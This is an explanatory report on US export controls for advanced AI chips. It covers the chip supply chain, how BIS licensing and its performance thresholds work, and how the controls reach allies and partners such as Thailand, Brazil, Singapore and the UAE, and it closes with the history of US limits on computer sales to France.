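# Export controls on advanced AI chips and whether supplier governments restrict their allies and partners

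## Who supplies AI chips and what counts as restricting a partner

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about who may buy the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States has the most far-reaching controls because American companies design most of these processors. Since 2022 it has barred Nvidia, the largest of those companies, from selling its leading AI chips to China, which remains the main target. But Nvidia has customers all over the world, so the US government can also withhold chips from friendly countries. The newest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires government permission for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). None of the five is an adversary of the United States.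 How much the rule restricts them depends largely on how American officials handle the applications, which is much harder to observe than the rule itself.

### From design to finished chip

An AI chip begins as a design, a set of files describing billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Nvidia, in California, sells far more of these chips than anyone else. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, about double that of a year before. AMD, also in California, is the best-known rival, though Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, thought it might not be taking any share of the AI market from Nvidia. Google may be the more serious competitor. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the American firm Broadcom. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom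 shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power. All four companies are American, so the US government has jurisdiction over chip design whichever of them gains market share.

None of the four manufactures its own AI processors. They send their designs to a contract chipmaker, or foundry, which for advanced AI chips is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came next with 5.9%, and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares count chips of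 every kind, including those for cars and phones, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processors. The ten largest foundries together took in $53.49 billion that quarter, a little over half of what Nvidia alone earned in nearly the same three months.

Taiwan's government can control exports from the island. The United States also claims authority over many chips that TSMC makes, under its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

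High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed very close to the processor, so that the processor does not sit idle waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, supply nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) put SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. (The shares add up to 101%, presumably from rounding.) Samsung may already have taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported that Bernstein's research arm used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. According to the same statistics, 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September went to Malaysia,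 which illustrates that a state can both buy finished chips and be part of the supply chain that produces them.

Foundries and memory makers in turn depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes equipment for coating, etching and cleaning wafers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, sell machines that deposit thin layers of material, etch them and inspect the result. The Dutch, Japanese and US governments each license exports from their own territory, and they do not always agree. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Its latest *Annual Report to Congress*, for fiscal year 2025, describes chipmaking equipment as a particular concern among the areas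 where allied controls differ from American ones.

An Nvidia chip in a Bangkok data centre is typically designed in the United States and manufactured in Taiwan with Korean memory, using Dutch, Japanese and American machines. Several governments could in principle interrupt its supply. The United States has by far the strongest position because it controls the design directly and can restrict much of the rest of the production that relies on its technology.

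### What a licence is

An export control makes a sale abroad depend on the government's consent. The American controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The controls cover chips based on computing power and group countries by risk. They still apply after the first sale, so a company in one foreign country may need American permission to transfer its chips to another country.

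A licence is permission to export, and a licence requirement means that an exporter must have one before shipping. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by a Washington think tank, describes the procedure. BIS has nine days to do an initial review of an application. It may then refer the case to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a higher body. BIS must settle the application or send it to the president within 90 days, though the 90-day period is paused in a few circumstances, such as while the applicant answers a request for more information.

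BIS can grant the licence, deny it, or return the application without a decision. It can also attach conditions, which may change late in the process. Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO, Congress's auditor, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with standard licence terms.

BIS approved 85% of the nearly 38,000 licence applications it processed in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). That figure covers all controlled goods, so the approval rate for AI chips could be much higher or lower. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that buyers who now need a licence can no longer buy.

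### Allies and partners

An ally is a state that has a defence treaty with the supplier state, or formal ally status under the supplier's law. A partner is a friendly state with neither, whose firms may lawfully buy the supplier's technology. The other NATO members are allies of the United States by treaty, as are Japan and South Korea, each under its own defence treaty. The formal status in US law is "major non-NATO ally", which brings privileges in arms purchases and military research but no promise of defence.

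Some of the countries that matter most for chip controls are awkward to place:

- Thailand is an ally on both counts. It belongs to the Manila Pact of 1954, and it has been a major non-NATO ally since 2003.
- Brazil is an ally too, which may surprise some readers. President Trump gave it the formal status in 2019, and it is a party to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defence pact for the Americas that few people have in mind when they list US alliances.
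- Singapore is a partner. American ships and aircraft use its bases, but it has neither a defence treaty with the United States nor the formal status.
- Switzerland is neutral, and therefore a partner.
- The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a partner, although people often call it an ally. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, did so, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described the UAE and Saudi Arabia as "key military allies". The UAE's actual title, which it received from President Biden in 2024, is "major defense partner". Saudi Arabia is different, since President Trump announced major non-NATO ally status for it in November 2025.

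With Malaysia and Indonesia as partners, the November 2026 rule therefore covers two allies and three partners.

The legal distinction is a poor guide to who needs a licence. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into A:5, a group of trusted countries. Ata (2026) noted in *Major US boost for UAE* that no Arab state had been in the group before. Freifeld reported that the UAE's government and approved companies there can now buy AI chips without a licence. Four months later BIS imposed a licence requirement on Thailand and Brazil. For now, an approved company in Abu Dhabi can buy American AI chips more freely than a local company in Bangkok or São Paulo, even though the UAE has no formal alliance with the United States.

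### A scale of restrictions

"Restriction" can mean anything from a remark at a press conference to a flat no. Suppose a cloud company in Norland, an invented state on good terms with the United States, orders 20,000 AI chips from an American designer. Six different things might happen to it, roughly from mildest to most severe:

1. Threat or proposal. A US official tells reporters that chips for Norland may soon need licences. No rule changes and the order ships.
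2. Licence requirement. BIS issues a rule and the designer has to apply. BIS says yes five weeks later, and the company gets all 20,000 chips.
3. Condition. BIS grants the licence on the terms that inspectors may count the chips twice a year and that the company rents none of them to Chinese customers.
4. Delay. The application sits at BIS for eleven months. Nobody has refused anything, but the company has an empty data centre.
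5. Quota. The United States caps Norland at 50,000 chips a year. Other buyers have already taken 42,000, so the company gets 8,000.
6. Refusal. BIS denies the application and the company gets nothing.

Refusal concerns a particular application or buyer. A cut-off goes further: the supplier state refuses all further supply to Norland as a country.

The order is only approximate. A quota far above what a country wants to buy restricts it little, while a long delay can hurt more than a prompt refusal, after which the buyer at least knows to look elsewhere. Delay is also unusually harmful in this market. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a company waits seven months for its chips, they will make up about half as large a share of the world's computing power when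 they arrive as they would have on the day it applied.

The November rule counts as a restriction on partners, although one could reasonably object that its target is China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) presented it as a measure against China, whose companies rent computing power in Malaysian and Thai data centres, and that seems right about the motive. But a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence too, while qualifying buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States do not, provided the exporter reports the sale, as Morrison Foerster explained. Because the burden falls on local firms and other foreign ones, the rule belongs at the second step of the scale until there is evidence of something stronger.

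### What outsiders can see

BIS publishes its rules, and law firms analyse them within days. Morrison Foerster's analysis of the November rule came out on the day the rule took effect. Individual decisions are harder to observe because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications and their outcomes from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The second step of the scale is therefore nearly always visible, while conditions, delays and refusals mostly become public only when someone chooses to disclose them.

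BIS does publish some totals, but they are of limited help. In calendar year 2025 it processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days. BIS compared this average with the 90-day limit and the 2024 average of 60 days, and concluded that it was working quickly. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, compared it in a July 2026 letter with 38 days in 2023 and concluded that BIS was working slowly. The average covers every product and destination, so neither comparison shows how BIS treats allies or AI chips. The average also excludes pending applications, whatever their destination. In the industry survey behind the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some applications had been pending for one to two years, though most of those probably concern China.

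Counting denials is a worse way to measure restriction, because applications can also be returned without a decision. JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments* reports that BIS denied only 2% of applications in fiscal 2023. BIS approved 85%, so about 13% ended some other way, presumably in most cases by going back to the exporter undecided. The State Department licenses arms exports separately, and one of its officials gave rare figures for a single ally. He said that his office had denied three of nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea over three years, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. He also said that it had approved about 82% and returned nearly all of "the remaining 28%", but those percentages add up to more than 100%. On either figure, hundreds of applications were returned, compared with three denials. He attributed the returns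 to incomplete paperwork and missing information, which may well be the whole explanation. But a government could also return applications as a polite way to turn down an ally, and the statistics would look the same.

The closest available measure of licensing delays for allies comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association. Its member data, reported by Transport Topics, show that chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice the 2023 average for all goods. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the association lobbies for faster licensing and the two averages cover different sets of goods. More importantly, licensing officers had been told early in the new administration to suspend all processing for a time, which delayed allies along with everyone else.

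The CSIS survey from early 2026 has a similar problem. Of its respondents, 56% reported average license reviews of more than 180 days, but the results do not separate allied destinations from others. Only 31 people gave substantive answers, and they were reached through trade associations with a stake in the result. The seven firms that did not name China as a primary market still reported a median review of 135 days, compared with 210 days for the twenty that did. This suggests, though from very few firms, that slow licensing is not limited to exports to China.

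Governments could publish more about their export licensing. The UK government's *Strategic export controls* (2026) provides licensing statistics for each destination country. The accompanying *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports 10,921 decisions on standard individual licences in 2025 and gives the proportion that officials settled within 20 and 60 working days. An equivalent US table for AI chips would show much of how the United States treats its allies and partners, without revealing any one company's order.

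Company filings can reveal an action that the government has not announced, if it is large enough to matter to investors. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the US government had told it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and that it took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. A blocked order from a university in Brazil would be too small to appear in a filing. The billing data in filings also cannot show how many chips a partner received or requested. Nvidia's revenue from customers with Singapore invoices rose 80% to $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025, but the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere", in the company's words, and 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there came from customers based in the United States, as Fortune (2025) reported.

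The press is often the only source on held licence applications, and its reporting is sometimes very good. In the summer of 2025, officials confirmed that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China again, but reporters learned from unnamed sources that no licence had yet been issued. Such stories rely on people with reasons to talk, usually frustrated exporters or officials on the losing side of an argument, and other documents then repeat them. Warren's letter cites Politico and trade newsletters for its statement that BIS was holding applications indefinitely, so it shows a senator's concern but doesn't independently confirm the reports. Coverage also favours well-known companies. A mid-sized buyer in Jakarta that gave up after waiting a year would have little reason to complain publicly, especially if it planned to apply again.

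## How US law controls a chip sold in a friendly country

Suppose a Thai-owned company in Bangkok that rents out computing power orders 1,000 H100s from Nvidia in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736* allows a company to export without a licence unless the regulations require one. To find out whether they do, Nvidia's lawyers have to check what the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will use it for.

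### What the chip is

Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. AI chips come under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. Some products already had another number, for instance because they encrypt data. These stay under that number, in a paragraph marked "z", and the chip controls still apply to them.

Entry 3A090 has an upper tier of processors, "a", and a lower one, "b". The tier depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

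TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

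Manufacturers' data sheets already include the factor of 2, so one multiplies the advertised speed in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) by the bit length to get the TPP. However, Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100, 3,958 TFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense operations, which don't use this shortcut, so the relevant speed is half that, or 1,979 TFLOPS. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The calculation for 16-bit numbers gives the same result because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

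A chip's TPP can vary with the bit length used to calculate it, and BIS uses the highest value. Nvidia's B300, which began shipping in 2025, does about 5,000 dense TFLOPS at 8 bits, for a TPP of 40,000, and about 15,000 at 4 bits, for a TPP of 60,000.

| Chip | Dense TFLOPS | Bit length | TPP (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,900 |
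| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the upper tier. The H100 has more than three times that TPP, and the B300 more than twelve times. A designer could stay below the threshold by splitting a large chip into several small ones, so BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres. A chip with a performance density of 5.92 or more is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 1,600.

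The lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as some denser chips with a lower TPP. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, falls just outside the tier with a TPP of 2,368. Most gaming chips are also excluded, because a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres comes under 3A090 only if its TPP reaches 4,800.

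### Where it is going

The regulations sort countries into groups, and a country can be in several. Groups A:1 to A:4 broadly follow membership of international control regimes, while A:5 and A:6 contain countries that BIS trusts with wider exemptions. Japan, South Korea and most NATO members are in A:5. The D groups list countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4), or that are under US arms embargoes (D:5). The groups that matter for AI chips are D:1, D:4 and D:5.

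Thailand is not in any D group in the current list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Until 19 November 2026, Nvidia could have shipped the H100s to Bangkok without a licence. On that day BIS put into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which names Thailand and the four other newly controlled countries individually, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Naming them individually let BIS control chip exports to them without moving any into a D group, which would have affected other goods as well. The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so the number of named countries could grow quickly.

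Singapore's position is particularly strange because chip exports to it now need a licence, even though it is in A:6 and not in any D group. Under the 2023 rule, countries in A:6 were exempt from the chip licence requirement even if they were also in a D group.

In the November rule, BIS writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence", because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same 3A090 chip as before. The use of "Super Intelligence" does not imply that anyone has built a machine more intelligent than people.

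### Who buys it and for what

A chip can need a licence because of who is buying it, even if it is going to one of America's closest allies. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips go. For example, they need one to supply a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Tokyo. BIS said that without this requirement Chinese companies could set up servers in third countries and train their models there.

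For a while it was unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, traced the confusion to the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme. BIS had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into this scheme, and when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed too. BIS told them on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

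The Bangkok company has a Thai parent, so this test doesn't restrict it, but the company also can't use the November rule's exemption for American-owned buyers.

An export can also require a licence because of its end use or end user. This applies if the exporter knows that the chips will go into certain weapons programmes, to certain military users or to a company on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that need licences for specified goods. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking where the chips will go. The November rule added data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a set threshold to the covered end uses.

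Nvidia might still avoid applying for a licence if it could use a licence exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* defines this as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. Few exceptions have ever been available for powerful AI chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) found only three for the original controls on China, RPL, GOV and TSU, which cover things such as replacement parts, government use and some software.

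In October 2023 BIS created another licence exception, called Notified Advanced Computing. It allowed exporters to ship lower-tier data-centre chips, and upper-tier chips not meant for data centres, if they had a written purchase order. Exporters had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer before shipping to China or other embargoed countries, but not before shipping to Saudi Arabia or Vietnam. The exception did not cover upper-tier data-centre chips such as the H100, which a cloud company in Riyadh or Hanoi would most want.

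### How BIS reviews the application

Nvidia now has to apply. BIS and the other agencies judge the application under a review policy, which tells officials which way to lean:

- Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to.
- Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular chips, buyer and use without a stated leaning.
- Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why this sale should be different.

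In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial for Macau, the D:5 countries and companies headquartered in any of them, and a presumption of approval for other destinations. Exports of the same chip to Jordan and China thus both needed licences, but officials were supposed to approve those for Jordan and deny those for China. If BIS treats Thailand as it treated friendly countries in 2023, the Bangkok company should expect a licence, but it can't be sure when, because a presumption of approval does not shorten the wait. BIS may also attach conditions.

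The US has since loosened its policy towards China for some chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Covington (2026) named two chips that qualify: AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which has the computing power of an H100 and more memory. The MI325X's TPP is less than 1% below the limit, so the bureau presumably set the limit with that chip in mind.

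An independent American laboratory must test the chips. Sales to China under the licence may not exceed half of the exporter's sales of the same chip for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The concession covers only exports from the United States, so a shipment of the same chips from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

BIS can also signal how it intends to treat a single company. In July 2026, it announced in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it "intends to favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The announcement would make it much harder for an official to justify refusing MGX, although it is neither a licence nor an exemption.

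### Chips made in Taiwan

H100 chips sold to a buyer in Bangkok may never enter the United States. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and a manufacturer there or in another country can install it in a server and ship the server to Thailand. Ordinary export controls apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them, so they would not give the US government authority over this sale.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some chips made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the version for advanced computing in two steps. It first checks whether the chip meets the performance thresholds and is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC's most advanced factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so their output meets the direct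 product condition even when the chip's designer is not American. BIS then checks whether the destination and the parties are within the rule's scope. If the chip meets both tests, it is subject to the Export Administration Regulations as though it had been exported from the United States, and whoever ships it from Taiwan must comply.

The rule's geographical scope has grown since 2022, when it applied to advanced chips for China. In 2023 BIS extended it to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, except those also in A:5 or A:6, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operate. The Diffusion Rule made the scope worldwide. When BIS repealed most of that rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster called a major development. A chip from Taiwan can now be subject to American law on its way to any country, although other tests still determine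 whether it needs a licence. BIS can therefore add another country to its list without first extending its jurisdiction.

A foundry can't always tell what a customer's chip is for. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told manufacturers to treat it as a warning sign if a design had more than 50 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion) and came with high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 BIS required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in the upper tier of 3A090. BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on approved chip designers, approved packaging companies or designers who meet set criteria.

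The November 2026 rule closes some of these routes to designers in countries that need licences for AI chips, which appear to include the five newly listed countries. If so, a start-up in Singapore that wants TSMC to make an advanced chip it designed may face more paperwork, even if it buys nothing from Nvidia.

### After delivery

The chips remain under American jurisdiction after the Bangkok company receives them. Sending some to a sister company in Vietnam is a re-export, while selling some to another firm in Bangkok or putting them to a different use is a transfer within the country. Both can need a licence, and the company has to work through the same tests that Nvidia did. Since 2023, BIS has required exporters to put the classification on the commercial invoice, including whether a 3A090 chip belongs in tier a or tier b, to help later owners recognise what they have.

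BIS long treated renting out the chips differently from selling them. In 2009 and again in 2014, it took the position that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia, and the data centre's owner needed no American licence to serve it.

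BIS still holds that position but has narrowed it by regulating the chips in the data centre. If the Bangkok company starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold next year, this counts as a change of use and the company must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company bought the chips second-hand and had no dealings with the original exporter. The company also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, because an American chip inside a Taiwanese server still counts as American for this purpose.

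### Which countries have needed a licence since 2022

| From | Where exporters needed a licence for chips like the H100 | Friendly countries affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, including Hong Kong; Macau from January 2023 | None |
| November 2023 | Countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless also in A:5 or A:6; companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, anywhere | The Gulf states, Egypt, Jordan, Vietnam and others |
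| January 2025 | The whole world on paper, but in practice as before | No additional ones in practice |
| July 2026 | As before, except for the UAE's government and approved companies there | Some buyers in the UAE freed |
| November 2026 | As before, plus five named countries | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil |

The 2023 extension, the most important one for allies, applied the licence requirement to about 40 countries besides China and Macau. BIS justified this by the risk that chips would be re-exported from those countries to China. Six of them were formally major non-NATO allies at the time: Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Pakistan and Qatar. The United States has therefore required licences for AI chips going to some of its allies since 2023, three years before it did so for Thailand and Brazil.

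BIS decided where AI chip exports needed a licence by using country groups that already existed for other reasons, rather than by listing the places from which chips were likely to reach China. Exports to Kuwait needed a licence because Kuwait was in the missile technology group, while exports to Malaysia did not because it was in no D group. The existing groups were convenient for BIS and for exporters, who already knew them, but they were a crude guide to where smugglers would go. The November 2026 rule partly corrects this.

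Israel and Jordan are both major non-NATO allies in D:4, but only Israel is also in A:6. The exemption therefore let exporters send AI chips to Israel without a licence, while they had to apply for a licence to send them to Jordan. Cyprus avoided the licence requirement on two grounds. It too was in A:6, and the State Department had suspended the arms embargo that put it in D:5, with effect from 1 October 2023, just over two weeks before BIS announced the new controls. The Federal Register's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) confirms that the suspension effectively removed Cyprus from D:5.

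Under the 2023 formula, the UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026 would have freed every buyer there from needing a licence, except those with a parent company in an embargoed country. But BIS added a separate licence requirement for the UAE, so only the government and approved companies benefit. Membership of a trusted group is now a rather poor guide to whether a buyer can get AI chips freely.

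Between May 2025 and November 2026, the text of the law was misleading. In June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations, still required a licence for upper-tier chips going to "any destination worldwide", which, read literally, included Canada and Japan. BIS was enforcing the requirement only for the D-group countries and for companies with headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. To learn this, an exporter had to consult BIS's guidance or a lawyer who knew it.

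### Letters to single companies

BIS can impose a licence requirement without changing a rule. Several end-use provisions in the EAR let it tell an individual company that specified exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a prohibited use. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it.

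On 26 August 2022, the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring it, from that day, to get a licence to send the A100, then its leading AI chip, or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The government said it was addressing the risk of military use. Five days later, Nvidia told investors that the requirement might affect about $400 million of expected sales to China in that quarter. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published general controls on such chips for China, so the letter had in effect applied part of the rule early.

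A second notice concerned friendly countries. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed a licence requirement on some A100 and H100 products for certain customers and regions, "including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries or the customers. The Commerce Department replied that it had not blocked chip sales to the Middle East. Both statements can be true, because sales that require a licence can still be approved. But for some months before the October 2023 rule, some buyers in the region were subject to an unpublished American restriction.

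BIS had given companies 30 days to prepare for the October 2023 rule. In the third notice, on 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A100 and H100. A buyer in Qatar who had hoped to take delivery from Nvidia before the original deadline lost 25 days.

Letters can also restrict products that a published threshold doesn't cover. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence because of the chip's low TPP, until the government told the company in April 2025 that it needed one. Washington's orders to single companies have also gone beyond hardware. In June 2026 it used one to stop foreign use of two Anthropic models.

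## Earlier limits on computers sold to friendly states

Between the 1960s and the 1990s the United States restricted computer sales to several friendly states, mostly because it feared the machines would help design nuclear weapons. The best-documented cases are France, a treaty ally; India, at most a partner, since it had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union; and Israel, a major non-NATO ally since 1987. Officials argued about whether to sell to France in memos that have since been declassified, but no comparable records about AI chips are public.

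### CoCom: allies as fellow sellers

From 1950 to 1994, most NATO countries and Japan belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception, so the United States could veto a British computer sale to the Soviet Union. The Times reported that Arthur Humphreys, the managing director of the British firm International Computers, told a parliamentary subcommittee that Soviet customers often insisted on ordering items the embargo rules did not permit. He said the company was often unsure whether it had won an order.

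CoCom's limits on what allies could sell did not apply to sales between members. When the United States wanted to block a computer sale to France, a fellow member, it had to use its own law.

### France's weapons laboratory

The CDC 6600, which Control Data Corporation of Minnesota released in 1964, was the world's fastest computer, about three times as fast as the previous record holder. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted machines of this class. The CEA ran civil nuclear research, but its weapons division was trying to develop a hydrogen bomb.

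The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) stated that American policy was to oppose "the development of nuclear forces by additional states" unless those forces were assigned to NATO. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk took this to mean that the United States should deny France anything that would significantly help it build an independent nuclear force or make the United States look like a major supplier of one. In everything else, he wrote, the United States should cooperate with France "as with any other friend and ally".

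Rusk was undecided about two pending computer sales. He thought the main question was whether blocking them would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering in trade. Yet in the same letter he urged quick approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. The United States had promised such supplies in a 1959 agreement, and Rusk feared that France would see a refusal as a broken commitment. No such agreement covered the computers, so they were easier to refuse than the uranium.

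Washington refused to license a computer export to France's atomic energy commission (CEA) in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013). Newspapers reported a refusal in May 1966, so there may have been more than one. In October 1966 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, and the French finance minister, Michel Debré, agreed that the CEA's civil side could buy American machines but its weapons division still could not. The civil side received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

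On the scale, this was a refusal, but it applied to a single customer. Other French buyers had little trouble. Mounier-Kuhn counts 148 large computers in France in 1969, more than in any other country except the United States. It's also doubtful how strictly the CEA separated civil from military use. Amouyal (1990), in *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972*, wrote that it continually acquired the most powerful computers available for both civilian and military research, and that it was for many years IBM's largest customer outside the United States. That does not prove weapons designers used the machines sold for civil work, but France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, less than a year after the 6600 arrived.

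In 1970 President Nixon decided to help France with its ballistic missiles, as the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* documents. That decision undercut much of the rationale for the computer ban, but the ban stayed in place. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told the French that the United States would consider a request for a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, sympathetically, and the weapons division ordered one. The officials handling the licence application in 1975 balked because their only written guidance was still the 1964 memorandum and the 1966 letters.

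Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, tried to clear up the confusion for Kissinger. Fowler had argued in 1966 that the Limited Test Ban Treaty could be read as prohibiting sales of advanced computers to France. They saw little basis for that reading but agreed that the policy itself had clearly ruled the sales out. IBM had obeyed the ban and was angry that a competitor might not have to. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed approving one advanced computer and letting France choose the manufacturer. Kissinger rejected the proposal, and in November a French official asked about the request again, as recorded in the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

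By May 1976 Kissinger had changed his mind, and in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* he recommended an exception because the French programme was so advanced that a refusal would at most slow it somewhat. The French might also get around a refusal by combining several less powerful American computers that they already owned. But he wanted to tell the French only after satisfactory talks with President Giscard d'Estaing, hoping for French help on matters such as nuclear exports. The refusal had by then lasted about eleven years for the weapons division, and it is unclear from this record when it ended, because Ford marked no decision on the memo.

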